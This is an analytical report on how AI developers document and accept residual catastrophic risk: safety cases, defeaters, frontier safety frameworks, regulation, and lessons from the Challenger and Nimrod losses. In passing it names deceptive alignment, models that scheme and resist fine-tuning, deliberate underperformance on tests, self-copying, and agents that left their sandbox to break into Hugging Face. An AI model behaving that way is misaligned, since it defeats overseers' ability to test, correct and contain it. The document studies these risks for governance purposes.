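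Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team writing a safety case look for defeaters itself, then ask colleagues who didn't work on the case, and then bring in third parties. They cite an outside review that found a missile defence system could launch a missile by accident.

To investigate the doubt, the developer could look for better evidence about detection. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining automated analysis of dark web chat groups with intelligence that companies' security centres share. The second source adds most if it picks up attacks that the first one misses. The rule is

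new confidence ÷ old confidence = P(new evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(new evidence),

where both probabilities on the right take the old evidence into account. Suppose the team is 60% confident in the one-day claim, and the second source then does well in a trial. It would do so 90% of the time if the claim were true. If the claim were false, a source that sees different attacks might do well only 30% of the time, and confidence would rise to

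0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 82%.

A source that covers mostly the same attacks might give good results 80% of the time even if the claim were false, so confidence would rise only to about 63%.

The team could refute the defeater with strong enough evidence, but Barrett and colleagues think investigators would more likely confirm it. The developer could then make the model worse at novel attacks and test it again, or change the argument to allow more time for detection. If it allowed four weeks, for example, the total would be 28 + 5 + 1 = 34 days, and the developer would need new evidence about damage because its historical record covers only seven days.

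To show how acceptance works, Barrett and colleagues assume that only a minor doubt about timing remains, because monitoring would detect every novel attack but might take longer than a day. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, the team sets this doubt aside and weighs the rest of the evidence. Someone then judges separately whether the risk from late detection is acceptable.

The assumption that the doubt is minor matters because the whole argument is about how quickly the developer can react. An attack that does $100 million of damage a day does $700 million in seven days, which is under the limit, but $3.4 billion in 34 days, which is more than three times the limit. A team that called the doubt minor because it was only about timing could approve a model that causes this much damage.

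### The missing step

Barrett and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 requires somebody to assess the risk of accepting a residual doubt but doesn't provide a method. This gap is serious because the assessment determines whether a developer may leave a possible catastrophe unaddressed.

This step is especially hard for novel attacks. The developer can't foresee them, so it relies on monitoring. To accept a doubt about the monitoring, it has to estimate how often unforeseeable attacks would escape detection and how much damage they would do. Barrett and colleagues expect the same problem with other harms from frontier AI, and suggest that developers put more emphasis on resilience, which would mean arguing that the damage would be tolerable whatever form the attack took. That argument might work for a billion-dollar theft, but it would be much harder to make about an engineered pandemic.

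The researchers also note that residual doubts are "minor by definition". If so, a team needs to assess the risk from a doubt before classifying it as residual. Without an agreed method for doing this, the team could simply call the doubt minor and use that label in place of an assessment.

Barrett and colleagues would like future guidance to cover how a residual doubt affects the rest of the argument, how likely the problem is to occur, and what harm could result. They also tentatively propose adding a category of doubt to Bloomfield and Rushby's, which concern the argument's logic, its evidence, and whether valid steps suit the situation. The new category would cover events outside the developer's control, such as a change in what attackers can do.

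### Fifty copies of one model

A probability for each defeater might help a developer judge which doubts matter most. Barrett and colleagues wanted experts to estimate these probabilities using the Delphi method, in which panelists make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. They lacked the time and access to recruit people, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The panel had up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

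They ran the procedure ten times for each of the template's eight defeaters.

| Doubt about the template | Mean estimate that it holds |
|---|---|
| Attackers have better training data than the evaluators | 73% |
| Harm from novel attacks outpaces monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attack methods stay secret | 69% |
| Combined test scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
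| Evaluators under pressure choose tasks that favour the developer | 66% |
| Evaluators can't see how others have enhanced the model | 62% |
| The model schemes and resists fine-tuning meant to reveal its abilities | 19% |

If the eight doubts were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be about 1 in 3,700. The template is unfinished, and Barrett and colleagues expect a real developer to fix most of the problems, so this figure is less damning than it sounds.

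The means varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but this is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because every panel member is the same model with the same knowledge. Giving more weight to steady answers could also reward an expert for ignoring good arguments from the others. Some of the numbers are hard to interpret. For example, one item reads "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed", and it's hard to say what would make a statement with "may" in it false.

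Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 general questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. They found it was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that events it called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. The panel also made less extreme predictions. A cautious forecaster can be well calibrated without being good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, so this result doesn't show that the panel can judge doubts about a safety case. For now, Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts, perhaps with help from AI.

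### Why the numbers are hard to justify

Even with good estimates for each part of an argument, the developer has to combine them. The seven-day argument has seven parts: three pieces of evidence, three assumptions about whether that evidence is relevant and reliable, and the assumption that no time passes between steps. Barrett and colleagues gave each part an invented probability. If the parts are independent, confidence in the seven-day claim is

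0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

Assurance 2.0 also offers a more cautious calculation, which adds up the doubts and subtracts them from 1. It gives a lower bound that doesn't require independence:

1 − (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2) = −0.5.

A probability can't be negative, so the bound is zero.

To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard to achieve, for example in the claim that executives would shut down a profitable model. The seven-day claim is a small fragment of a safety case. If a full case needed ten independent fragments like it, each at 95% confidence, overall confidence would be about 60%.

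Some of this pessimism comes from the arithmetic. The parts aren't independent, since the same team and budget may support detection, revision and shutdown. Adding a claim lowers the total unless the claim is certain, so a thorough safety case can score worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to correct for this by hand, but two assessors might then reach different totals from the same evidence.

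Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the totals are useful for comparing versions of an argument but shouldn't be trusted as a measure of confidence. Practitioners seem even more sceptical. In 19 interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 people viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. One alternative is to put the probability inside the claim, for instance "the chance of losses above $1 billion is no more than 1%". The developer then has to argue for that figure directly, instead of claiming there is no unacceptable risk and attaching a confidence score afterwards.

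### Which doubt to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues also propose a way to rank defeaters. The team starts with those that threaten the argument's logic, and then takes those that would force the largest changes if confirmed. It gives each of the rest a score:

(probability that the doubt holds + confidence gained by refuting it) ÷ effort.

The team can weight the three terms, but the example weights them equally. It compares the doubt about slow detection with evidence that managers under pressure won't follow the shutdown procedure. The inputs are again invented and don't come from the panel. Refuting the doubt about detection would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the doubt about shutdown would raise it to 0.20. The scores are

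- slow detection: (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38;
- ignored shutdown procedure: (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85.

The team should therefore investigate detection first. Barrett and colleagues point out that the probabilities are about ten times as large as the gains in confidence, so the probabilities largely determine the score unless the team changes the weights.

A bigger problem for catastrophic risks is that the score ignores how much harm a failure would do. If the team used the panel's 19% for scheming and gave it the same gain and effort as slow detection, scheming would score (0.19 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 0.45, the lowest of the three, however much damage the team expected it to cause. Assurance 2.0 requires the team to resolve every defeater eventually, so in principle the ranking affects only the order of the work. But a team facing a launch date will be tempted to accept the lowest-ranked defeaters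 without resolving them.

### Who accepts the risk, and what they write down

Feakins and colleagues apply established safety engineering to residual risk. The developer has to document every action it took to reduce the risk, whatever the named risk owner then decides. They think this record helps the developer check that it was systematic and lets outsiders see that the developer took the right actions at the right stages.

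Their case study starts from the goal that a frontier system doesn't lead to catastrophe, and examines two events that could defeat that goal. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while hiding different ones. The other is a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer has to give evidence of controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This is broader than the cyber template, which mostly concerns a finished model.

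The case study only partly fills the gap that Barrett and colleagues found. In the weapons example, the owner finally accepts the risk that the model may flatter users more, a side effect of training it on human ratings. Feakins and colleagues don't estimate how likely the model still is to help with a weapon. They make clear that the owner is responsible for deciding whether that likelihood is acceptable, but they don't explain how the owner should decide.

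A good record at least makes it easier for someone else to find the mistake later. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter et al., 2026) reviews 46 papers and sets out 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. A card should include who raised the doubt and how, the reasons for dismissing or prioritizing it, its likelihood and severity, the limits of any fix, the remaining risk, and what would reopen the question. Gohar and colleagues also want the card to keep rebuttals and rejected arguments, because that reasoning can be lost when people leave. For the doubt about slow detection, the most valuable entry on the card would be the assumption that only timing was at stake, since a later reader could challenge it. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two case studies but haven't yet tested them with users.

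### Reviewing a decision when an assumption changes

The invented log entry for a training run had a review date and a list of events that would reopen it at once. Safety engineers have developed the idea of reopening a judgment when circumstances change into what they call dynamic safety cases. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) describes them with an example from aviation. Engineers usually write a safety case when they design a system, but the system and its surroundings then change. The aim of a dynamic safety case is to keep checking, while the system is in use, whether the original assumptions still hold.

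For the doubt about slow detection, the developer could proceed as follows:

1. State the assumption in a form that someone can measure: monitoring detects every novel type of attack within one day.
2. Choose an indicator, such as the time between the first known use of a new attack and its detection.
3. Set a trigger. Any delay of more than a day reopens the decision.
4. Trace the consequences through the argument, from the one-day claim to the seven-day claim, the $1 billion limit and the conclusion that the model is safe to deploy.

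The last step takes the most work. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change forces many others, and warns that poorly structured documents make these further changes hard to find. A developer that has mapped which claims depend on which can find them much faster.

If reviews took place every six months with no trigger, a false assumption would on average remain in the safety case for three months after the evidence against it appeared. A trigger could start the review the same day. It would also save effort, because nobody would have to reread a sound argument when nothing relevant had changed.

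But a trigger works only if somebody notices the event. If monitoring misses a novel attack completely, the indicator records no delay, and the log looks the same as if there had been no attack. Gohar and colleagues add that existing systems for continuous assurance need triggers specified in advance and can't deal with changes in context. A review date is therefore still useful as a backstop, especially if the reviewers look for changes that nobody thought to monitor. Practical applications also remain scarce, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which applies the idea to robots that work alongside people.

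The developer should also decide in advance what happens to the system during the review. In the seven-day plan, the model stays online for the five days it takes to revise the safety case, so the public bears the risk during that time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious monitoring alerts is stricter, because work stops if the doubt is still unresolved.

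## What company frameworks and laws require developers to record

A developer writes a log entry or answers a defeater only for a risk it has already decided to analyse. It makes much of that decision in its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which catastrophic risks it will test for and how it will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that have published one since a 2024 summit in Seoul. A risk left out of the framework normally gets no threshold or safety case, so the rules for inclusion can exclude a risk before anyone has argued about its probability.

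### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains unusually explicit rules. OpenAI tracks a capability, which means testing covered models for it and preparing safeguards in advance, only if the risk it creates is

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm;
- measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm;
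- severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars;
- net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with those attackers or at that cost, using the tools of about 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or would have no feasible way to prevent it once the outcome had occurred.

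Three areas met all five in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

Unlike the other criteria, measurability depends on how good the available tests are, not on how dangerous the capability is. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked areas as those where the company has "mature evaluations". Suppose one risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, but nobody knows how to test for it. Another has the same chance of killing 5,000, and a good test exists. OpenAI would track only the second, even though the expected deaths are 1,000 a year from the first and 5 a year from the second.

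OpenAI has a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't meet the criteria for its first list. For these it promises to develop threat models, work on better tests, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The five entries are acting alone over long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests, surviving and copying itself, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons.

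None of the five areas has its own capability threshold that would hold up a release, though some matter indirectly. For example, if a model shows long-range autonomy and has also reached a threshold in a tracked area, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment. If a model can survive and copy itself, OpenAI may move that capability to the tracked list. It would then still have to write the threshold, even though it already had a model with that capability.

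OpenAI gives two kinds of reason for the nuclear entry. The first is that a weapon requires fissile material, which is hard to get, and this is evidence of a low probability. The second is that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which explains why OpenAI has no adequate test but isn't evidence that the risk is small. Because OpenAI states both reasons, readers can at least tell them apart.

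OpenAI gave a less useful explanation for dropping persuasion, which it had tracked under the first version of the framework. It removed persuasion from both lists in 2025, arguing that many of the challenges need solutions from society as a whole and that its own usage rules already forbid political manipulation. It also said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criterion they fail. A critic would need to show how manipulation could do damage on the required scale if the problem was severity, but might be able to reopen the question with a good test if it was measurability.

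The other criteria also leave room for judgement. For example, whether an AI-assisted pandemic counts as "net new" depends on whether the description of the outcome includes who started it, because a state laboratory could perhaps have started a pandemic in 2021 but an amateur could not. OpenAI allows such detail, which makes the criterion fairly easy to meet, but whoever writes the description has a lot of influence over whether an outcome qualifies.

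### What happens to a risk on the list

OpenAI may never write a full safety argument for a risk, even one it tracks. It first runs automated tests on the model and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. If the scores stay below levels OpenAI set in advance, its Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model hasn't reached a threshold and recommend no further action. OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning. Smaller or adapted versions of that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have significantly increased, so the same finding can cover several models.

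A negative finding can of course be wrong. Suppose that one model in five has really crossed a threshold, and that the tests miss one in ten of those but never raise a false alarm. The chance that a model has crossed the threshold despite passing is

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem by treating test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. But it doesn't require the advisory group to estimate how often the tests miss a dangerous model, and without that estimate nobody can do the calculation above with real numbers.

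If a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report, the closest thing in the framework to a safety case. The report covers the ways the harm could happen in the planned deployment, the safeguards against each, how well they work, any notable limitations of the evidence, and the residual risk. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI doesn't define that phrase numerically.

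OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. They can decide without the advisory group's participation, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. For major releases, OpenAI publishes its reasoning, possibly with redactions.

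OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, and find that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic had such a clause too. Stelling and colleagues criticize these clauses because they tie a company's standards to its competitors' behavior rather than to an absolute level of risk. If five developers each reason that they add little to a danger the others have already created, all five can record a small increase in risk while the total risk stays large.

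### A revision that came late

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, the higher of the framework's two thresholds. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework. The company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to the model Astra, which was nearing the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

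On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first time it had given a model that rating. The announcement linked to the April 2025 update, so OpenAI apparently applied the old text, which called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI may have specified them in the announcement's section on safeguards instead of in a new framework. Either way, anyone checking the decision needs more than one document to find out which rules applied.

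### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind's framework explicitly requires safety cases. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. In the February 2025 version, which the MIRI essay quotes, a model that reaches one of these levels can't go on general release until "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case for that level adequate. The rule doesn't apply to a model that stays below every level. Like OpenAI, the company writes detailed arguments only about risks that its tests have already flagged.

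Google DeepMind and OpenAI differ more over the risk they will accept. Stelling and colleagues rate Google DeepMind highest of the twelve companies, at 50%, for connecting its thresholds and safeguards to an argument about residual risk. For example, Google DeepMind explains why it would be dangerous for someone to steal a particular kind of model, then recommends a matching level of security. OpenAI scored 25% on the same criterion.

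Google DeepMind is vaguer about what counts as an acceptable risk. It refers to "severe harm" without defining it, and it has no acceptance rule for misalignment. Stelling and colleagues quote its explanation that the levels for misalignment are exploratory and illustrative, so "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". This leaves a reviewer with no standard for judging a safety case about a scheming model, though it's reasonable to be tentative about a poorly understood danger.

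### What European and Californian law add

Stelling and colleagues describe two laws that now use these frameworks. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal deployment. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

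Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A court can check a company's claim that a safeguard "will" stop 99% of attacks, but it is hard to see how a company could ever violate a statement that it "may consider" further safeguards as appropriate.

OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to comply with both laws. It defines systemic risk as "foreseeable and material" risk of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. The framework reflects OpenAI's interpretation of its duties, and a regulator might interpret them differently.

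The legal threshold is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework. A cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage would be fifty times the legal figure but too small to count as severe under the framework. However, the legal definition counts only harm from a "single incident", so thirty separate accidents that killed 40 people each would not reach the threshold of 50 deaths, despite causing 1,200 in total. A risk that a company judges not to be "material", or never foresees, also falls outside the definition and the duties that depend on it.

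The second framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier, so the company seems to have brought it back to comply with the law. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but it has set no capability tiers for manipulation. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

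When a risk does count as systemic and OpenAI judges the residual risk acceptable, it promises to document why, along with reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The Preparedness Framework contains no such promise, but Anthropic's pilot sabotage report has a similar list of reopening conditions. OpenAI reports the results of its assessments in a Model Report and publishes details in system cards.

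Under the European rules, OpenAI updates the Model Report if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, for instance by further training or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether an update is due, which is at the longer end of Anthropic's interval. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. Because of the first exception, the six-month check might miss cases where criminals find better ways to use an unchanged model, unless somebody had already noticed that the justification for accepting the risk no longer held.

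| Decision | What OpenAI writes down | Who can see it | When OpenAI looks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a risk off the tracked list | General criteria, and reasons for some exclusions | Anyone | Periodically, or after significant new information |
| Finding a model below a threshold | Test results and the advisory group's reasoning | Company leaders; employees and the public get summaries | When a new or changed deployment could plausibly cross the threshold |
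| Accepting a systemic risk | A justification and the conditions under which it might fail | The public gets details in system cards | When something undermines the justification; every six months for the most capable models |
| Materially changing the legal framework | The change and the reasons for it | Two oversight boards; the public within 30 days | At least every 12 months |

The record is weakest in the first row, where a mistake would be hardest to notice. OpenAI does not promise in either framework to keep a separate entry for each risk it considered and judged too small, too remote or too hard to measure. The change log in the last row helps a little, because it should show when OpenAI drops a category it used to cover.

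Documentation of risks from internal use is also weak. California also requires developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models, but OpenAI doesn't describe those summaries in its framework. It applies the framework to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Its definition of loss of control includes evading a developer's controls, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did when they left their sandbox. An outsider couldn't tell from the framework alone whether OpenAI would have had to record its reasons for accepting that risk.

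ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control". The lawsuit could reveal internal assessments that OpenAI has never published, but only after the harm they were supposed to prevent.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues carried out their study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management. They adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. They scored every framework on every criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the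 results for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The companies did especially poorly on thresholds, residual risk and excluded risks.

| Practice | Result |
|---|---|
| Defining how much risk is acceptable | Meta 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%; almost all the others below 10% |
| Stating that limit as a probability combined with a severity | No company did so; the highest partial credit was 10% |
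| Showing that safeguards keep residual risk within the limit | Google DeepMind 50%; half the companies 10% or less |
| Setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse | No company above 10% |
| Explaining why some kinds of risk were left out | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 above 10% |
| Looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified | No company above 10% |

The second row explains much of the third. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't state what probability of it would be acceptable, so nobody can show that the residual risk is below the limit. Likewise, a company that calls a risk negligible under one of these frameworks has no stated probability to compare it with.

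Cohere did explain one exclusion. It set aside nuclear and radiological risks, and AI that acts or copies itself autonomously, because it considered studies of their likelihood too immature and often lacking a clear theory of how the harm would happen. This is a blunter version of OpenAI's measurability criterion. Cohere deserves credit for recording its reason, because readers can now object that poor studies leave the probability unknown rather than low.

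Frameworks can also get weaker. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. In between, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't tell sensible revisions from lowered standards unless companies log and justify their changes.

The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company could score well while breaking its promises, and a careful one that publishes little would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could earn points for a threshold that is set far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study covers a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026, and OpenAI published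 its legal framework after that, so both companies might score differently today. But the scoring method is unlikely to explain the low marks for stating an acceptable probability, because readers who look for that number in the frameworks won't find one.

### Unreasonable confidence, or a start that can improve

Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer go further than the SaferAI study in their MIRI essay about unanticipated dangers, in which they speak for themselves and not for the organisation. They think the frameworks rest on an assumption, which companies never defend, that any risk a framework doesn't address is small enough to leave out.

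Their clearest example is again persuasion. In the policy they reviewed, Anthropic said that it didn't yet understand the dangers of highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments. It also promised to make a "compelling case" that none of the threats it wasn't evaluating posed a substantial risk. They argue that Anthropic can't make that case for a danger it says it doesn't understand. It could justify leaving persuasion out with a well-supported claim that the chance of catastrophe from it is below some percentage, but not with a lack of understanding. They seem right about this, and the same argument applies to OpenAI's measurability criterion.

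They also object to how companies write about test results. When quoting companies, they insert the missing words in braces, so that Google DeepMind's measures apply to models that "{we assess to} pose risks". Without those words, a negative test result reads as a fact about the model, and the record omits the chance of a false negative.

Leaving a route off the list can even make it more dangerous. Collman, Rogero and Brewer note that if a system is very good at finding gaps, covering 99% of the ways in might stop only 1% of its attempts. An engineer can estimate the probability of a random equipment failure and then decide whether to guard against it. But a hacker, or a model that training has rewarded for getting round obstacles, is more likely to use an unguarded route, so the estimate that justified leaving the route unguarded may no longer be true.

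They propose that companies publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the residual risk they would accept, even if the numbers are guesses. They expect critics to attack the numbers, which is a large part of why they want them published. Numbers for poorly understood risks are hard to justify, as Barrett and colleagues found with the cyber template. But a guess of "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000" would still be more informative than "sufficiently minimized", because it would show how little the company knows.

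Some of the criticism is out of date. The essay faults OpenAI's December 2023 framework for assuming that tests reveal everything a model can do, but the 2025 version explicitly treats test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The 2025 version also drops the 2023 promise to keep searching for "unknown-unknowns", which the essay had praised.

The frameworks can be defended as a first attempt that companies can already see how to improve. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one company has already made each of those commitments, so others can hardly call them impractical. Explicit rules also give critics something specific to evaluate. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, partly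 because it covers misalignment in models that OpenAI uses internally. The article still found the safeguards against misalignment inadequate and criticized OpenAI for not saying how much assurance those safeguards had to provide.

A company that copied the best existing practices from its competitors would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. It could add a risk officer, auditors and clearer rules about who makes decisions. But no company has published an acceptable probability of catastrophe or a serious method for finding unknown risks, so it couldn't copy those. The frameworks can improve on the questions that matter most for screening out a risk only if some company does something new or a regulator requires it.

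Collman, Rogero and Brewer accept that good risk management usually takes an industry decades of trial and error. Cars had been mass-produced for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt appeared. They think society could tolerate that delay because each crash killed only a few people, while the worst outcome of frontier AI has no such limit.

The oil industry reportedly often distinguishes "known" risks, which a company has formally documented along with either a plan to reduce them or a manager's explicit sign-off, from "unknown" ones. A risk counts as unknown if the organisation had not expected it, even if some employee had. OpenAI could apply this practice to persuasion without waiting for better science, by writing a single page that states which criterion persuasion fails, who decided that, and what evidence would return it to the list of tracked risks.

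## How the Space Shuttle and Nimrod programmes justified fatal risks in writing

NASA and the British Ministry of Defence each lost a crew to a failure mode they had already documented. In January 1986 a joint in one of the Space Shuttle Challenger's booster rockets leaked, and all seven people aboard died. NASA had listed such a leak as capable of destroying the vehicle, written down why flying was still acceptable, and signed a waiver. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing fourteen people. Its safety case listed the fire hazard that probably destroyed it, and officials had rated that hazard "tolerable".

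### The Critical Items List

NASA's engineers applied Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, the method that Clymer and colleagues later adapted for AI, to all of the Shuttle's flight hardware. If a part's failure could cause the loss of a life or the vehicle, the part went on the Critical Items List as Criticality 1, or as 1R if it had a backup. NASA's policy was not to fly with such parts, so each one needed a waiver. To get it, engineers wrote a "rationale for retention", an argument for keeping the part as it was. Each rationale served a similar purpose to a safety case for a single failure mode, though NASA didn't call it one.

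After the Challenger accident, a National Research Council committee audited the system in *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988). It found that the engineers who had designed a part generally wrote the rationale for it. NASA managers said that these engineers had to prove their case, but the committee found no documented, objective standard of proof. In the meetings it watched, a waiver apparently went through unless someone asked for further work, so in practice the burden of proof fell on anyone who objected.

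NASA also had safety specialists, whose hazard analyses were supposed to take a broader view. In most of the cases the committee reviewed, the specialists had copied the engineers' rationales into their own reports. The National Research Council described professional safety engineers as "left out of the loop".

Before the accident, the two most serious categories contained 2,369 items. A manager who spent ten minutes on each would have needed about ten working weeks. NASA's instructions gave all the items equal priority, which the committee thought could make flying less safe by drawing attention away from the most likely failures. Criticality 1 parts on the orbiter had also failed 56 times in flight without the predicted disaster, which probably made the label easier to ignore.

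### How the booster seal lost its backup

Thiokol, NASA's contractor, built each Shuttle booster from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with the second as a backup for the first. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. If it opened far enough, the second ring would lose contact with the metal.

According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Ray drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed. The Commission found no reply to either.

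In November 1980 NASA listed the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning it had a backup. In the same entry, NASA admitted that it didn't know whether the second ring would seal once the pressure in the motor passed about 40% of its maximum. After more tests, Marshall's managers accepted in 1982 that they couldn't count on the second ring, and that December they changed the rating to Criticality 1.

Relying on only one working ring should have made the booster joint harder to justify. Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a new rationale for flying on that basis, but he also argued in it that the second ring would stay in place. He later told the Rogers Commission that he had been "hoping for 1R", the rating for parts with a backup. Glynn Lunney, who helped approve the waiver, assumed there would be two working seals unless the parts happened to fit together unusually badly. Nobody had written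 that qualification into the critical items list or the waiver. L. Michael Weeks signed the waiver for NASA headquarters in March 1983, a week before the next launch, and recalled that people thought of the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

The people who approved the new rating therefore still didn't really believe in the danger it recorded.

To support that conclusion, the engineers cited 18 Shuttle motors tested or flown without a failure and 1,076 successful joints on the Air Force's Titan III rocket. The National Research Council noted that they had not discussed the differences between the Titan and Shuttle joints, the damage already seen on Titan O-rings and on the Shuttle's second flight, or a failure in a Shuttle burst test. No one updated the rationale as more damage appeared.

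The record of success was weak evidence even without those omissions. Eighteen motors without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to 15% per motor. A Shuttle flight used six joints of this kind, so by the 3/n rule the Titan record allowed a failure rate of up to

6 × 3/1,076 ≈ 1.7% per flight,

or about one flight in 60, even if the two joints had been identical.

### Damage that came to count as normal

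Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. The Rogers Commission documented what they did when it happened.

| Flight | What engineers found | Why the next flights went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness reviews |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | A ring with more erosion than the predicted maximum had sealed in a test |
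| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas had got past primary rings and heated a backup ring | "Limited exposure and redundancy" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded its backup | A stronger leak test would catch such a seal before launch |

After flight 41-B, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory, which left a margin of about 5%. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, pointed out that some of the data behind the erosion formula were twice what it predicted. The calculation also assumed that the ring would seal. On flight 51-B, a ring failed to seal and lost 0.171 inches.

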